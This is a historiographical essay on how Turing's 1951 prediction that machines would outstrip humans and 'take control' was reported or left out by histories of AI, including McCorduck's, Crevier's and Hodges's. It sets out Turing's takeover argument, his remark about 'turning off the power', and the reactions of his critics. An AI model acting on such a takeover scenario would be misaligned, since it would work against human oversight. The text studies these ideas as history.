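# How histories of AI before 2010 treated Turing's prediction that machines would take control

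## What Turing said and where it could be read before 2010

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician whose work laid much of the foundation of computer science. In 1936 he described an abstract "universal" machine that could carry out any computation, given the right instructions. Modern computers are based on that idea. He broke German naval codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, then designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. In 1948 he moved to Manchester University, which had one of the first working computers.

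In two talks from about 1951, Turing raised the prospect that thinking machines would surpass human beings, and in one of them he said that people should expect the machines to take control. This report calls these two texts the takeover passages. Gonçalves (2023) argues in *Irony with a Point* that most interpreters have either caricatured Turing's vision of the machine future or played it down. How far that is true of histories of AI and computing published before 2010 depends partly on what Turing claimed, which varies more than a single famous quotation suggests, and partly on what historians could find in print at the time.

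### The lecture to the '51 Society

Turing wrote "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" for a Manchester group called the '51 Society. The exact date is uncertain, but King's College, Cambridge, which keeps the typescripts, catalogues them as a lecture of about 1951. In *The Essential Turing*, a collection of Turing's main papers, Jack Copeland (2004) identifies the society as a radio programme that the BBC's Home Service produced in Manchester. A guest gave a talk, and a panel discussion followed.

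Most of the lecture is about whether such machines are possible. Turing questions the commonplace that nobody can make a machine to think for you, and contends that machines could simulate the human mind very closely, including its mistakes. He then sketches how one might work. The machine keeps a record of everything said to it and by it, along with "indexes of experiences" that it uses to look up what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad. A schoolmaster teaches it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and a tape of random digits adds some variety to its choices. Late in its education, the machine would begin to remember its own earlier thoughts and work out better rules for choosing. When Turing predicts at the end of the lecture that machines will overtake people, he is therefore describing machines that learn, and whose teacher need not know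 how they work inside.

Turing predicts the takeover in the last paragraph of the lecture. He first assumes, "for the sake of argument", that these machines are a genuine possibility, and proposes to consider the consequences of building them. The rest of the passage is conditional on that assumption, but the phrase doesn't imply that he thought it far-fetched, since he had spent the whole lecture defending it.

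Turing next predicts opposition. Some would be religious, unless toleration had advanced a good deal since Galileo, and some would come from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He says the intellectuals would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. (A handwritten insertion in the typescript adds that they would also be trying to understand what the machines were trying to say.) He makes his central prediction almost as an aside, to explain why the intellectuals would be so busy. He thinks it probable that, once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

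Turing also says that the machines would not die and that they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He does not explain why either point matters, but his reasoning is probably that people pass on their skills slowly and lose them at death, while the machines could keep accumulating theirs. He concludes, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He adds that this would happen in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

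Before his "therefore", Turing has given reasons to expect machines that are cleverer than people and keep improving, but he has not said what the machines would want, how they would gain power, or why people could not stop them. His argument supports the growth of intelligence much better than it supports the loss of control. He also gives no date and does not say whether anyone should refrain from building the machines. The passage does not include the idea, later standard, of machines designing better machines. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, made that idea central in 1965 with his "ultraintelligent machine", which would surpass all human intellectual activity and could therefore design still better machines.

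Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a people who have destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them. Turing also cited it in his 1950 paper, whose bibliography lists the three chapters called "The Book of the Machines", though with the date 1865. Butler's characters foresee the danger and prevent it, but Turing mentions only the danger. His reference to a satire in the last line also gave later readers a reason to take the whole paragraph lightly, and interpreters still disagree about how far he was joking.

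### The BBC talk of 15 May 1951

The other takeover passage comes from "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk Turing gave on the BBC's Third Programme, a national radio service for serious music, literature and talks. It was first broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July (Jones 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). Turing was the third of five speakers, after the physicist Douglas Hartree and the mathematician Max Newman.

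The main argument of the talk rests on universality, a digital computer's ability to imitate any other calculating machine when programmed to work out what that machine would do. If the brain is a sort of machine whose behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation, then a computer with enough storage and a suitable program will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that nobody knew how to write the program, and he guessed that it would need a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester.

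Near the end, Turing turns from what he calls the rational arguments to the irrational ones. He says many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they do not like it, and he can see why. "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do", he says, and he asks where that would leave us. He considers keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he introduces the idea with "Even if we could", so he does not commit himself to its working. Even if it did work, he says, people would "as a species, feel greatly humbled".

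Turing then compares the danger from machines with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us. He says this is hardly controversial in theory, but people have lived beside these animals for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer that they have stopped worrying. They assume that any such change is several million years off. Turing says the danger from machines is "much closer" and, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He calls it "remote but not astronomically remote", and certainly something that can give us anxiety.

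In context, that phrase makes the danger seem nearer, because Turing is comparing a thousand years with several million. The thousand years are also an outer limit, not a best guess. A writer who quotes only "remote" can make him sound calm. The BBC talk may look more cautious than the lecture, in which he said machines would not take long to outstrip us, but the lecture counts from the moment when machine thinking has begun and the talk counts from 1951.

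Turing's shorter-term forecasts are consistent with this. In the same broadcast he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that a listener would find it extremely difficult to tell its answers from a man's. In a radio discussion of January 1952, which Copeland also prints, Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing answered at least 100 years. He seems to have expected a convincing imitation within decades, a robust one after a century or more, and the danger at some unstated point within a millennium.

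Turing remarks at the end of the passage that speakers on this subject usually offer a grain of comfort by naming some human trait that no machine could ever imitate. He could offer none, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set". He still goes straight on to recommend the research, because trying to make a thinking machine would help people find out how they think. He does not, in either text, treat the danger as a reason to stop.

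Only the lecture contains the prediction that machines will take control. In the BBC talk, Turing speaks of danger, humiliation and being superseded, but leaves open whether people would stay in control. Gonçalves also distinguishes the two, reading the talk as about whether any other species, including machines, could surpass human beings in intelligence, and the lecture as about whether building such machines would be sensible. This fits the talk well but the lecture less closely, since Turing foresees opposition to building the machines but never considers whether the opponents are right.

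### The milder statements of 1948 and 1950

Turing touched on the same fears before 1951, in two texts that historians cite far more readily. The earlier, "Intelligent Machinery", is a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. Charles Darwin, his superior there, called it a schoolboy's essay and thought it unfit for publication. Copeland calls it the first manifesto of AI.

The report opens with five reasons why people assume that machines cannot be intelligent. Objection (a) is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have "any rivals in intellectual power". Turing says intellectuals feel this as much as anyone because "they have more to lose". He says everyone who admits the possibility agrees that it would be very disagreeable if it came true. People feel much the same, he adds, about "being superseded by some other animal species", which would be almost as disagreeable and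 is indisputably possible in theory. He later made a similar comparison in the BBC talk, where he named the pig and the rat. Objection (b) is the religious belief that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence".

Turing replies briefly that both objections are "purely emotional" and do not really need refuting. If someone feels that they do, he writes, little that one could say would help, though actually producing the machines might. But he concedes that so far as such arguments influence us, we are bound to feel "rather uneasy about the whole project, at any rate for the present".

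The second text is Turing's famous paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. The second objection he considers, "Heads in the Sand", is that thinking machines would have such dreadful effects that we had better hope they are impossible. He says that few people put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the matter. According to Turing, we like to believe that Man is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like a proof that he is necessarily superior, "for then there is no danger of him losing his commanding position". He adds that intellectual people probably feel this most strongly, since they value the power of thinking more highly than others do. Turing thinks the argument too insubstantial to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he writes, and suggests looking for it in the transmigration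 of souls.

Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, and the anxious intellectuals, the rival species and the religious scruple do recur in them. But in 1948 and 1950 Turing presents the loss of mankind's position as something other people fear, and argues that their fear does not show that thinking machines are impossible. He never says that the fear is groundless, which a careful reader of the 1950 paper might notice. In 1951 he says himself that machines would probably outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control. A historian who quotes only the "Heads in the Sand" objection therefore shows Turing teasing people who worry, without indicating that a year later he said much the same thing as they did.

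### The imitation game

The 1950 paper is famous for a test that Turing called the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. He starts from a parlour game for three players. An interrogator in one room questions a man and a woman in another, ideally by teleprinter so that their voices give nothing away. The interrogator has to guess which of them is the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. He asks this in place of "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

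Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

The imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a human, not whether it can do better than one, and visible superiority counts against the machine. Turing saw that an interrogator could identify a computer by its accuracy in arithmetic, and he replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. In his sample dialogue, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred. An author can therefore explain the game fully and accurately, including the objections, without reaching the question of what happens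 after machines match humans. Histories may omit the takeover passages simply because their authors treated the 1950 paper as the whole of Turing's thinking about intelligent machines, rather than because they wanted to hide those passages.

### When each text reached print

Whether a historian could have known better depends on the date. The four texts became available at very different times.

| Text | Date of origin | First in print | Later printings before 2010 |
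|---|---|---|---|
| "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (milder statement; imitation game) | 1950 | October 1950, in *Mind* | Includes *The Essential Turing*, 2004 |
| "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (takeover passage) | About 1951 | 1959, in Sara Turing's biography of her son, with errors | *Philosophia Mathematica*, 1996; *Machine Intelligence 15*, 1999; *The Essential Turing*, 2004 |
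| "Intelligent Machinery" (milder statement) | 1948 | 1968, in *Key Papers: Cybernetics* | *Machine Intelligence 5*, 1969, with errors; *Collected Works*, 1992; *The Essential Turing*, 2004 |
| "Can Digital Computers Think?" (takeover passage) | 15 May 1951 | 1999, in *Machine Intelligence 15* | *The Essential Turing*, 2004 |

The strongest of the four statements was in print from 1959, nine years before the 1948 report was published, but it was not easy to find. It appeared in *Alan M. Turing* (1959), a memoir by Turing's mother, Sara, published by the Cambridge firm Heffer. She divided the book into a biographical part and a shorter technical one, and warned in her preface that the technical matter "might prove wearisome to the general reader". Copeland places the lecture on pages 128 to 134, which almost certainly puts it in the technical part, in the chapter *Computing Machinery*. The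 biographical chapter with the more promising title, *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, fills only two pages in the modern edition. A reader who skipped the technical part could easily have missed the prediction. When Cambridge University Press reissued the book in 2012, it said the biography had been unavailable for many years.

Sara Turing also said in her preface that a publisher in Amsterdam would soon bring out her son's collected works. The volume on machine intelligence appeared thirty-three years later, in 1992. It reprinted the 1948 report, in the faulty text of 1969, but Jones notes with some surprise that it left out the BBC talk. Until 1999, anyone who wanted to read that talk had to consult an archive. King's College has Turing's annotated typescript, and the BBC's Written Archives Centre at Caversham has a transcript that its staff made from the recording, which does not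 survive. Archivists catalogued Turing's papers in 1977 and 1985 but missed a further typescript of the '51 Society lecture.

Few people probably remembered the original broadcast. Jones cites a 1949 estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a typical Third Programme broadcast, and the figure seems not to have grown over the next few years. That was around 1 per cent of the BBC's radio audience, while popular programmes on the other services drew a few million. Reception was poor in many parts of the country. But a disproportionate share of the listeners were academics and writers, so the talk may have reached more people who write books than most broadcasts with an audience that size.

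The known reactions hardly mention the danger. Jones found a single review, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*. Armstrong noticed the question of where we would be if machines could think. He said that he too disliked the idea, but because calling a machine's operations "thinking" misused the word, not because the idea frightened him. Christopher Strachey, then a schoolteacher and later a leading theorist of programming, wrote Turing an excited four-page letter after hearing the talk. He took up the suggestion that programming a machine to think would resemble teaching. Two listeners are a tiny sample, but both focused on whether machines could think and didn't discuss the consequences. Many later authors faced the same choice of what to discuss.

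These dates affect how much we can infer from an author's silence. A historian writing in the 1970s or 1980s could have found "A Heretical Theory" in Sara Turing's book, but could have learned of the BBC passage only from an archive or from someone who had worked in one. By 1996 "A Heretical Theory" was also in a philosophy journal. From 2004 a single Oxford paperback contained all four texts, with the two takeover passages about ten pages apart, so an author writing after that could easily have found them.

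### Four questions for each history

Which of Turing's texts an author cites helps show how the author handled his prediction. An author who cites Sara Turing's biography or *The Essential Turing* very likely had access to a passage where Turing predicts that machines will take control, but one who cites only the paper in *Mind* may never have seen such a passage.

It also matters which passages an author quotes, since an author can cite a text for its account of machine learning without mentioning its last paragraph. Quoting the "Heads in the Sand" objection does not amount to reporting the prediction, for the reasons given above. This report uses "omission" for a history that discusses Turing on machine intelligence but neither quotes nor reports either takeover passage. Claiming an omission requires checking the text, or at the very least the whole index. Memory or a missing index entry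 under "Turing" is not enough, because a prediction of this kind can turn up in a chapter on science fiction or on the future.

Many histories discuss machines taking over, but their authors may credit someone other than Turing with the idea. Butler wrote about it almost eighty years before him, and Good developed it further fourteen years after him. An author who traces the idea to Good alone has probably considered the subject but overlooked Turing's part in it.

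The last of the four questions is whether an author who mentions the remarks softens them, which in the sections that follow means presenting them as a joke, a cliché, a personal quirk or a minor aside. This is the hardest question to judge because Turing's own tone was mixed. He put his most alarming sentence at the end of a paragraph in which he pokes fun at professors, so an author who calls the paragraph playful is partly right.

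## Two histories built on interviews: Pamela McCorduck (1979) and Daniel Crevier (1993)

Turing died in 1954, before most of the people who built the field of AI started working in it. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier each wrote a popular history of AI that relied heavily on interviews with those people. They could ask the pioneers about their hopes and fears, but could learn about Turing only from print and other people's memories of him. When McCorduck's book came out in 1979, Turing's prediction that machines would take control was in print only in the lecture included in Sara Turing's biography of her son.

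McCorduck discussed Turing near the front of her book and the ethics and future of AI at the back, more than 230 pages later. In her outline of those last chapters, the only critic she names is Joseph Weizenbaum. She seems to have treated Turing as a founder and left him out of the discussion of danger, but the chapters may cover more than the outline does. There is even less evidence about Crevier. Neither book can be said to omit Turing's prediction until its text or index has been checked.

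### McCorduck and the people she interviewed

McCorduck, an American writer who had studied the humanities, wrote *Machines Who Think: A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence* (1979) for general readers. She never worked as an AI researcher, so the book isn't strictly an insider history, but she was very close to the insiders. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), she dates her acquaintance with the field to 1960. According to one chapter title, the computer scientist John McCarthy said "okay" to her plan for a history. She dedicated the memoir to her husband, Joseph Traub, and to Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher whom she calls the "dearest of friends".

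She was also frank about her sympathies. In *The Male Gaze*, a later chapter of the memoir, she calls the researchers "astonishing visionaries" and says their vision enchanted her.

McCorduck interviewed Marvin Minsky of MIT in October 1974 and Cliff Shaw in June 1975. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In her memoir she calls Simon, Newell, McCarthy and Minsky the "founding fathers of artificial intelligence, American geniuses all of them". A historian who starts from these four will naturally see Turing as a forerunner.

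Shaw told McCorduck in an interview that he had seen AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should make decisions. He contrasted this with the threat that science fiction writers kept describing. One interview can't represent all the pioneers, but if others felt as Shaw did, McCorduck would have heard dangerous machines described mostly as something novelists had made up, and the interviews would have given her no reason to look for the idea in Turing.

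A reviewer in *AI Magazine*, whose words later appeared in publicity for *Machines Who Think*, credited McCorduck with having "managed to forge the template for most subsequent histories", meaning both the order of events and the larger story she told about them. If she did leave out Turing's prediction, later authors who followed her template could have left it out without deciding to.

### Turing as the man who said yes

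McCorduck discusses Turing mainly in chapter 3, "The Machinery of Wisdom", which starts on page 48 and runs about 22 pages. She says in her outline that the chapter pays "close attention to Alan Turing", whom she calls a brilliant British logician. She credits him with helping to design one of the first computers and with much of the early work in AI. She then presents John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer, as his opponent, and says he held that computers would never be able to "think".

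This way of arranging the chapter makes the dispute about whether machines can think, with Turing arguing that they can and von Neumann that they can't. The 1950 paper suits this framing well because Turing spends much of it answering people who say that thinking machines are impossible. The takeover passages concern what would happen if Turing were right, so McCorduck could have written a full and fair chapter on the disagreement without mentioning his prediction.

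McCorduck could also have included Turing's prediction. It would make a striking end to a chapter on him, and 22 pages leave plenty of room for it.

Whether McCorduck used Sara Turing's biography affects how to interpret her silence about the prediction. The outline of chapter 3 doesn't show whether she did, but a reader with the book could check the bibliography, which begins on page 359, and the index, which begins on page 365. If the biography is listed, she had access to the lecture, though she could have missed it among the technical chapters. If it isn't, she may have known only the milder statements of 1948 and 1950.

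### Where McCorduck discusses resistance and danger

McCorduck returns to the human reaction to AI in several later chapters. Her outline gives each chapter's subject and, in most cases, the people she discusses.

| Chapter | First page | Subject, from McCorduck's outline | People named in the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, "The Machinery of Wisdom" | 48 | The computer as a medium for intelligent behaviour | Turing, von Neumann |
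| 8, "Us and Them" | 167 | Critics of AI, and why it provokes people to extremes | Mortimer Taube |
| 9, "L'Affaire Dreyfus" | 180 | AI's bitterest critic | Hubert Dreyfus |
| 13, "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?" | 305 | Whether people can create AI, and whether they should | Weizenbaum |
| 14, "Forging the Gods" | 329 | AI's central scientific claim, and its future | None |

Chapters 8 and 9 are in a part of the book called "Resistance". Taube, who wrote *Computers and Common Sense*, and Dreyfus, a philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, attacked AI mainly by arguing that it would not work. McCorduck had little patience with them. She presents Dreyfus as a committed mind that finds only what it expects to find, and she notes that a computer "walloped him at chess". Turing is hard to place in a dispute over whether machines will think, because he believed that they would more firmly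 than almost anyone and also expected them to take control.

Turing's milder statements would have fit naturally in Chapter 8, where McCorduck speculates about why AI upsets people so much. Turing had attributed this reaction to human pride, especially the pride of intellectuals. An author who cited this material would be using Turing to argue against the critics.

McCorduck did come to share this explanation. Near the start of her memoir she says that the dispute over whether machines really think "bores me". She writes that the people who keep it going deny that they are defending human superiority, but their passion makes her suspect that they are. Turing made almost the same diagnosis when he discussed the "Heads in the Sand" objection. She doesn't credit him at that point, and she may have reached it on her own after decades of listening to the argument.

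### Weizenbaum's warning and Turing's

Chapter 13 comes closest to the subject of the takeover passages. In it, McCorduck asks whether people can really create artificial intelligence and, if they can, whether they should. She then reviews Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) and the responses to it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple conversation program, in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed that people confided in it even when they knew it was a program. In his book he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can, above all those that call for compassion or wisdom, such as the work of a judge or a therapist.

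McCorduck had seen the same thing happen and had reacted differently. In her memoir, she recalls showing the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov around Stanford in 1965, when he asked to try a program of this kind, called Doctor. He typed that he was a bit tired. The program asked about his family, and he began to disclose his worries about his wife and children while McCorduck and several graduate students looked on in embarrassment. For her it was an epiphany, a connection between two minds, one of them human, and she writes that she "never thought it was wicked".

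Weizenbaum feared that people would hand over to machines decisions that only people should make, which could happen even if the machines, like ELIZA, were not clever at all. Turing, by contrast, expected machines to gain control because they would be cleverer than we are. A reader could accept either warning and reject the other. Weizenbaum thought that computers would never understand human concerns as people do, so he would have had little reason to worry about Turing's scenario. The two men come closest on how well people understand the machines. Weizenbaum was troubled by society's reliance on large programs that nobody fully understood any longer, and Turing had described machines whose own teacher need not know how they worked inside.

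If McCorduck discussed Weizenbaum and left Turing out, she had a good reason. She was asking whether people *should* create AI. Weizenbaum had written a book about what people should and shouldn't do with computers, his colleagues had replied to it, and the dispute had begun only three years earlier. Turing's prediction took up one paragraph, in which he never says whether people should refrain from building such machines.

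This defence is weaker for chapter 14, where McCorduck turns to the future. In most of her outline of the chapter, she compares AI's contribution to understanding the mind with evolution's contribution to biology, and describes the field as a bridge between science and art. But she ends by speculating about "future directions", and a prediction that machines would outstrip us and take control clearly fits that subject. The outline names nobody, so I. J. Good, Turing or both may appear in the chapter.

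McCorduck probably knew some version of the idea by then. In her 2019 memoir, she reports that "more than forty years ago" Ed Fredkin, a computer scientist then at MIT, said he expected mature AIs to find human beings dull and perhaps to keep them as pets. That places the remark before *Machines Who Think* was published in 1979. Fredkin's joke resembles the BBC talk in that humans lose their commanding position to machines that need not be hostile. McCorduck could therefore credit the thought to a living researcher without turning to Turing.

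### The 2004 edition and the memoir

A K Peters published a second edition of *Machines Who Think* in 2004, twenty-five years after the first. It keeps the original five parts in the same order and adds a new foreword, a timeline and an afterword. According to the publisher's description, the new material brings the story of AI up to date in "its scientific and its public faces".

By 2004, when her second edition came out, McCorduck had a better chance of finding Turing's two takeover passages, since both had been in print for five years. *The Essential Turing* was published that year, probably too late to help her. She kept the original parts in the same order, so Turing remained in the early history and the moral questions at the end. If she connected the two in this edition, she most likely did so in the afterword.

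Her outlook in these years was generally confident. In questions and answers about the book, she says that making difficult judgements and acting on them is a form of thinking, and that machines already do it, though mostly not in the way people do. She therefore agreed with Turing on the subject of chapter 3. She was also aware of the fear that AI arouses. In a piece for the website Edge, from which the *Dayton Daily News* printed an extract, she recalls more than fifty years of changing public opinion, including the view that AI is "horrendous, and will destroy the human race". She calls this one of several "extremes" that had lately given way to a more sensible recognition of AI's importance. Because she treated the fear as a matter of public opinion, she probably would not have looked for it in the work of Turing, the field's most admired forerunner.

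The memoir falls outside the period of this comparison, but it shows how she handled the subject once it had become respectable. In the opening chapter she says the Singularity, the point at which machines become smarter than their creators, had begun to look like "maybe more than science fiction". She mentions the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI to reach human level by about 2029, and adds that a futurist's job is to be provocative. She treats two philosophers more seriously. She says that David Chalmers set out reasonable scenarios for the Singularity in 2010, and that Nick Bostrom concluded in 2014 that learning to control AI is the essential human task of the century. Fredkin's remark about pets comes between Kurzweil and the philosophers.

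Turing is missing from this list, although he had made the point decades before any of the four. In a lecture the same year, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the AI researcher Yorick Wilks did credit him, tracing the idea of superintelligence to Good's "ultraintelligent machine" and to Turing's BBC talk, which he quoted. Still, McCorduck was writing a memoir, so she naturally drew on people she had known or recently read. Later chapters of this very long book, including "Dissenters" and "Doing the Right Things", may well say more about danger. The opening list probably shows whom she thought of first, but it is weak evidence about the memoir as a whole.

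McCorduck had partly changed her mind about the danger itself. She says she ended with a "relatively serene and optimistic understanding, along with some grave misgivings".

### Crevier's history from inside the industry

Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993) is an insider history. Crevier taught engineering at the University of Quebec and was affiliated with the company Coreco, and *Publishers Weekly* described him as an AI entrepreneur. Like McCorduck, he wrote for the general public, and he drew on some of the same people. The magazine lists Minsky, Simon and Newell among the "guiding lights" whose observations he cites.

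The library catalogue's summary of Crevier's book starts with the Dartmouth conference in the summer of 1956, when ten young scientists met to consider whether a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. McCorduck also treats the conference as the turning point, but she reaches it only on page 93, after four chapters on earlier thinkers. According to the summary, the scientists expected to see every kind of human intelligence programmed into a machine in their lifetimes, and the results over the following decades were mixed. The pressing question in such a story is why progress was so slow, whereas Turing, who had died two years before the conference, worried about what would follow success.

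Crevier had more to read than McCorduck did, including Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing, which had been out for ten years. The full text of the BBC talk was still unpublished, so we can infer little about Crevier if he doesn't quote it. We could infer somewhat more if he doesn't mention the lecture.

*Publishers Weekly* reports Crevier's forecast that by about 2020 computers would be able to reason at the level of common sense, which no machine had yet managed. Turing claimed in his lecture that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to outstrip us. Crevier therefore had good reason to ask how long people would stay ahead of machines once they had common sense.

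The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer thought that Crevier set aside the "commanding implications" of his forecast to concentrate on the social history of the field. That judgement concerns the balance of the whole 386-page book and doesn't show what Crevier wrote in the closing chapter, where he turns to the machines of the future. He might credit the idea of machines taking over to Turing there, to Good, whose 1965 argument is the obvious alternative, or to the researchers he had interviewed. The review and the catalogue summary don't show whom he credits, or whether he, like McCorduck, discussed Turing separately from the future.

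## Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing (1983)

In 1983 the British mathematician Andrew Hodges published *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, a 587-page biography. It came out after McCorduck wrote her first edition but in time for Crevier to consult. The book isn't a history of AI, but anyone who later wrote one had to say something about Turing, and Hodges was the obvious source, so what he chose to tell affected their books too.

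Hodges knew Turing's BBC talk of May 1951, which was published sixteen years after the biography, but he wrote only a few sentences about it. He also described a newspaper row of 1949 in which a monk, rather than Turing, raised the fear of hostile machines. It is less certain whether he quotes the last paragraph of the '51 Society lecture, where Turing says that machines will take control.

### The standard life of Turing

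A reviewer wrote in the *London Review of Books* that before the biography appeared, "Alan Turing was not very well-known". In *The Turing Person*, the historian of mathematics Ivor Grattan-Guinness expected the book to remain definitive, with one possible exception. Hugh Whitemore drew on it for his play *Breaking the Code* (1986), which the BBC filmed ten years later. In 2012, the historian of science James Sumner wrote in *Turing Today* that calling Turing a figure in world history might have seemed grandiose in 1983 but had become the mainstream view.

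Later editions have new prefaces, but Hodges says on his web page for *Alan Turing: The Enigma* that the main text and notes have not changed. A historian who read a paperback in 1993 or 2009 was therefore reading what Hodges wrote in the early 1980s, before either takeover passage was easy to find elsewhere. Crevier, Margaret Boden (2006) and Nils Nilsson (2009) all published their histories of AI after the biography and could have taken their picture of Turing from it. Their citations would indicate how much each of them did.

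### What Hodges did with the 1951 texts

Jones, who studied the whole BBC series, found that Hodges discussed Turing's talk in only a few sentences, which point out that Turing was repeating ideas he had set out elsewhere, mainly in his 1950 paper in *Mind*. Jones agreed, but thought the talk was useful as a concise summary for non-specialists.

In a later note to page 453, published in his online *Update to Alan Turing*, Hodges recalls that Turing's mention of quantum mechanics in the talk had struck him. Turing's argument from universality required the brain's behaviour to be predictable by calculation, and Turing admitted that the physicist Arthur Eddington had thought such prediction impossible because of quantum indeterminacy. In 1983 Hodges commented only that this went back to Turing's reading of twenty years earlier.

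This shows that Hodges had read the talk, which at that time meant reading a typescript or transcript in an archive. The passage about danger comes near the end of the same short script, so he must have seen it. He chose to write about something else, whereas McCorduck may never have seen the talk.

Hodges's reason, that Turing was repeating himself, is sound for most of the talk. The argument from universality and the forecast about typed questions and answers are both in the 1950 paper. But the reason fits the passage on danger poorly, because Turing speaks there in his own voice, whereas in 1950 he had attributed the fear to other people. A biographer looking for new material in the May 1951 talk could have found it in that passage as easily as in the sentence about Eddington.

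Hodges's treatment of the '51 Society lecture is harder to judge. He could have read the lecture in Sara Turing's memoir of her son as well as in the archive. Gonçalves's article on how people have interpreted these remarks suggests that Hodges made little of them. It quotes Jack Copeland's and Diane Proudfoot's opinions of the remarks, but from Hodges it quotes only descriptions of Turing's character and politics. If Hodges had given an opinion about machines taking control, Gonçalves would probably have used it. Hodges might still have printed the paragraph with little or no comment, so the biography does not yet count as an omission in the sense used here. The places to check are the pages around 453 and the index entries for Butler and *Erewhon*.

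Hodges's way of telling the story may partly explain his brevity. In *Forty Years On*, a preface to the online update, he says he wrote as if he were watching Turing with "only a very limited vision of what lay ahead". He avoided anachronism, ended the narrative with Turing's death in 1954 and referred little to what came after. This approach gave him no reason to connect Turing with I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine of 1965. But Turing gave the talk in 1951, so Hodges could have described it without breaking any of these rules. Hodges also did not always keep himself out of the book; the *London Review of Books* reviewer observed that he often interrupts the story to give his own opinions on public questions.

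Hodges was more interested in what he saw as Turing's own doubts about AI than in the prediction that machines would take control. In *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page of his website The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, he says that the biography discussed the 1950 paper in light of these doubts, which centred on where to draw the line between thinking and living. Those doubts raise a serious question about whether machines could ever have human intelligence, and an author who is unsure of the answer has less reason to dwell on what would happen if machines exceeded it.

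### The newspaper row of June 1949

The fear of dangerous machines does appear in the biography, in its account of a public argument two years before the BBC talk. Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, began the argument on 9 June 1949 with "The Mind of Mechanical Man", a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons in London. He argued that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Gonçalves shows that Jefferson also had political and religious objections. He told his audience that picturing the mind as a machine suited political dogmas "inimical to man's happiness" and eroded religious beliefs that had supported social conduct.

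*The Times* reported the lecture the next day under the headline "No Mind for Mechanical Man". A reporter then obtained a reply from Turing, which the paper printed on 11 June. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, a digital humanities mailing list, quotes the reply more fully and cites where Hodges discusses it. Turing called the Manchester computer "only a foretaste of what is to come". He said that people needed some experience with the machine before they would know what it could do, and that it might take years to settle down to the new possibilities. But he saw nothing to stop it from entering "any one of the fields" in which people use their intellect and eventually competing there "on equal terms".

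Turing refused to make an exception even for sonnets, though he admitted that the comparison was a little unfair because another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better than a person could.

In this reply Turing predicts that machines will equal people, but he doesn't say they will surpass people or take control. The joke about sonnets goes a little further, since it imagines machines with tastes that people might not share. Turing returned to this idea in the '51 Society lecture, where the machines converse with one another.

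Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, took the reply very seriously. In a letter that *The Times* printed on 14 June, and that Hodges quotes on page 406, he urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves quickly from Turing's programme. He wrote that even "our dialectical materialists" (Marxists) would feel obliged to guard against the machines' possible hostility, "like Butler's Erewhonians". He added that those who believed human beings were free persons should ask themselves how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions, or might come to share them.

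Trethowan had therefore connected Turing's machines with *Erewhon* before Turing did so in print. Turing may well have followed the letters about his own interview, and his reference to Butler at the end of the '51 Society lecture could be a reply to Trethowan. But Gonçalves finds Butler's idea of machines as a rival species in Turing's 1948 report, which does not name Butler, so Turing could have known the novel for years.

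The two men also used Butler differently. Trethowan feared that machines would be hostile and recalled that the Erewhonians had protected themselves, while Turing mentioned neither hostility nor protection.

How the episode reads depends on whether Hodges also prints the close of the lecture, where Turing reaches a conclusion close to his critic's. Without it, the fear of a machine takeover seems to belong only to a worried monk, and Turing appears as the man who provoked him with a joke.

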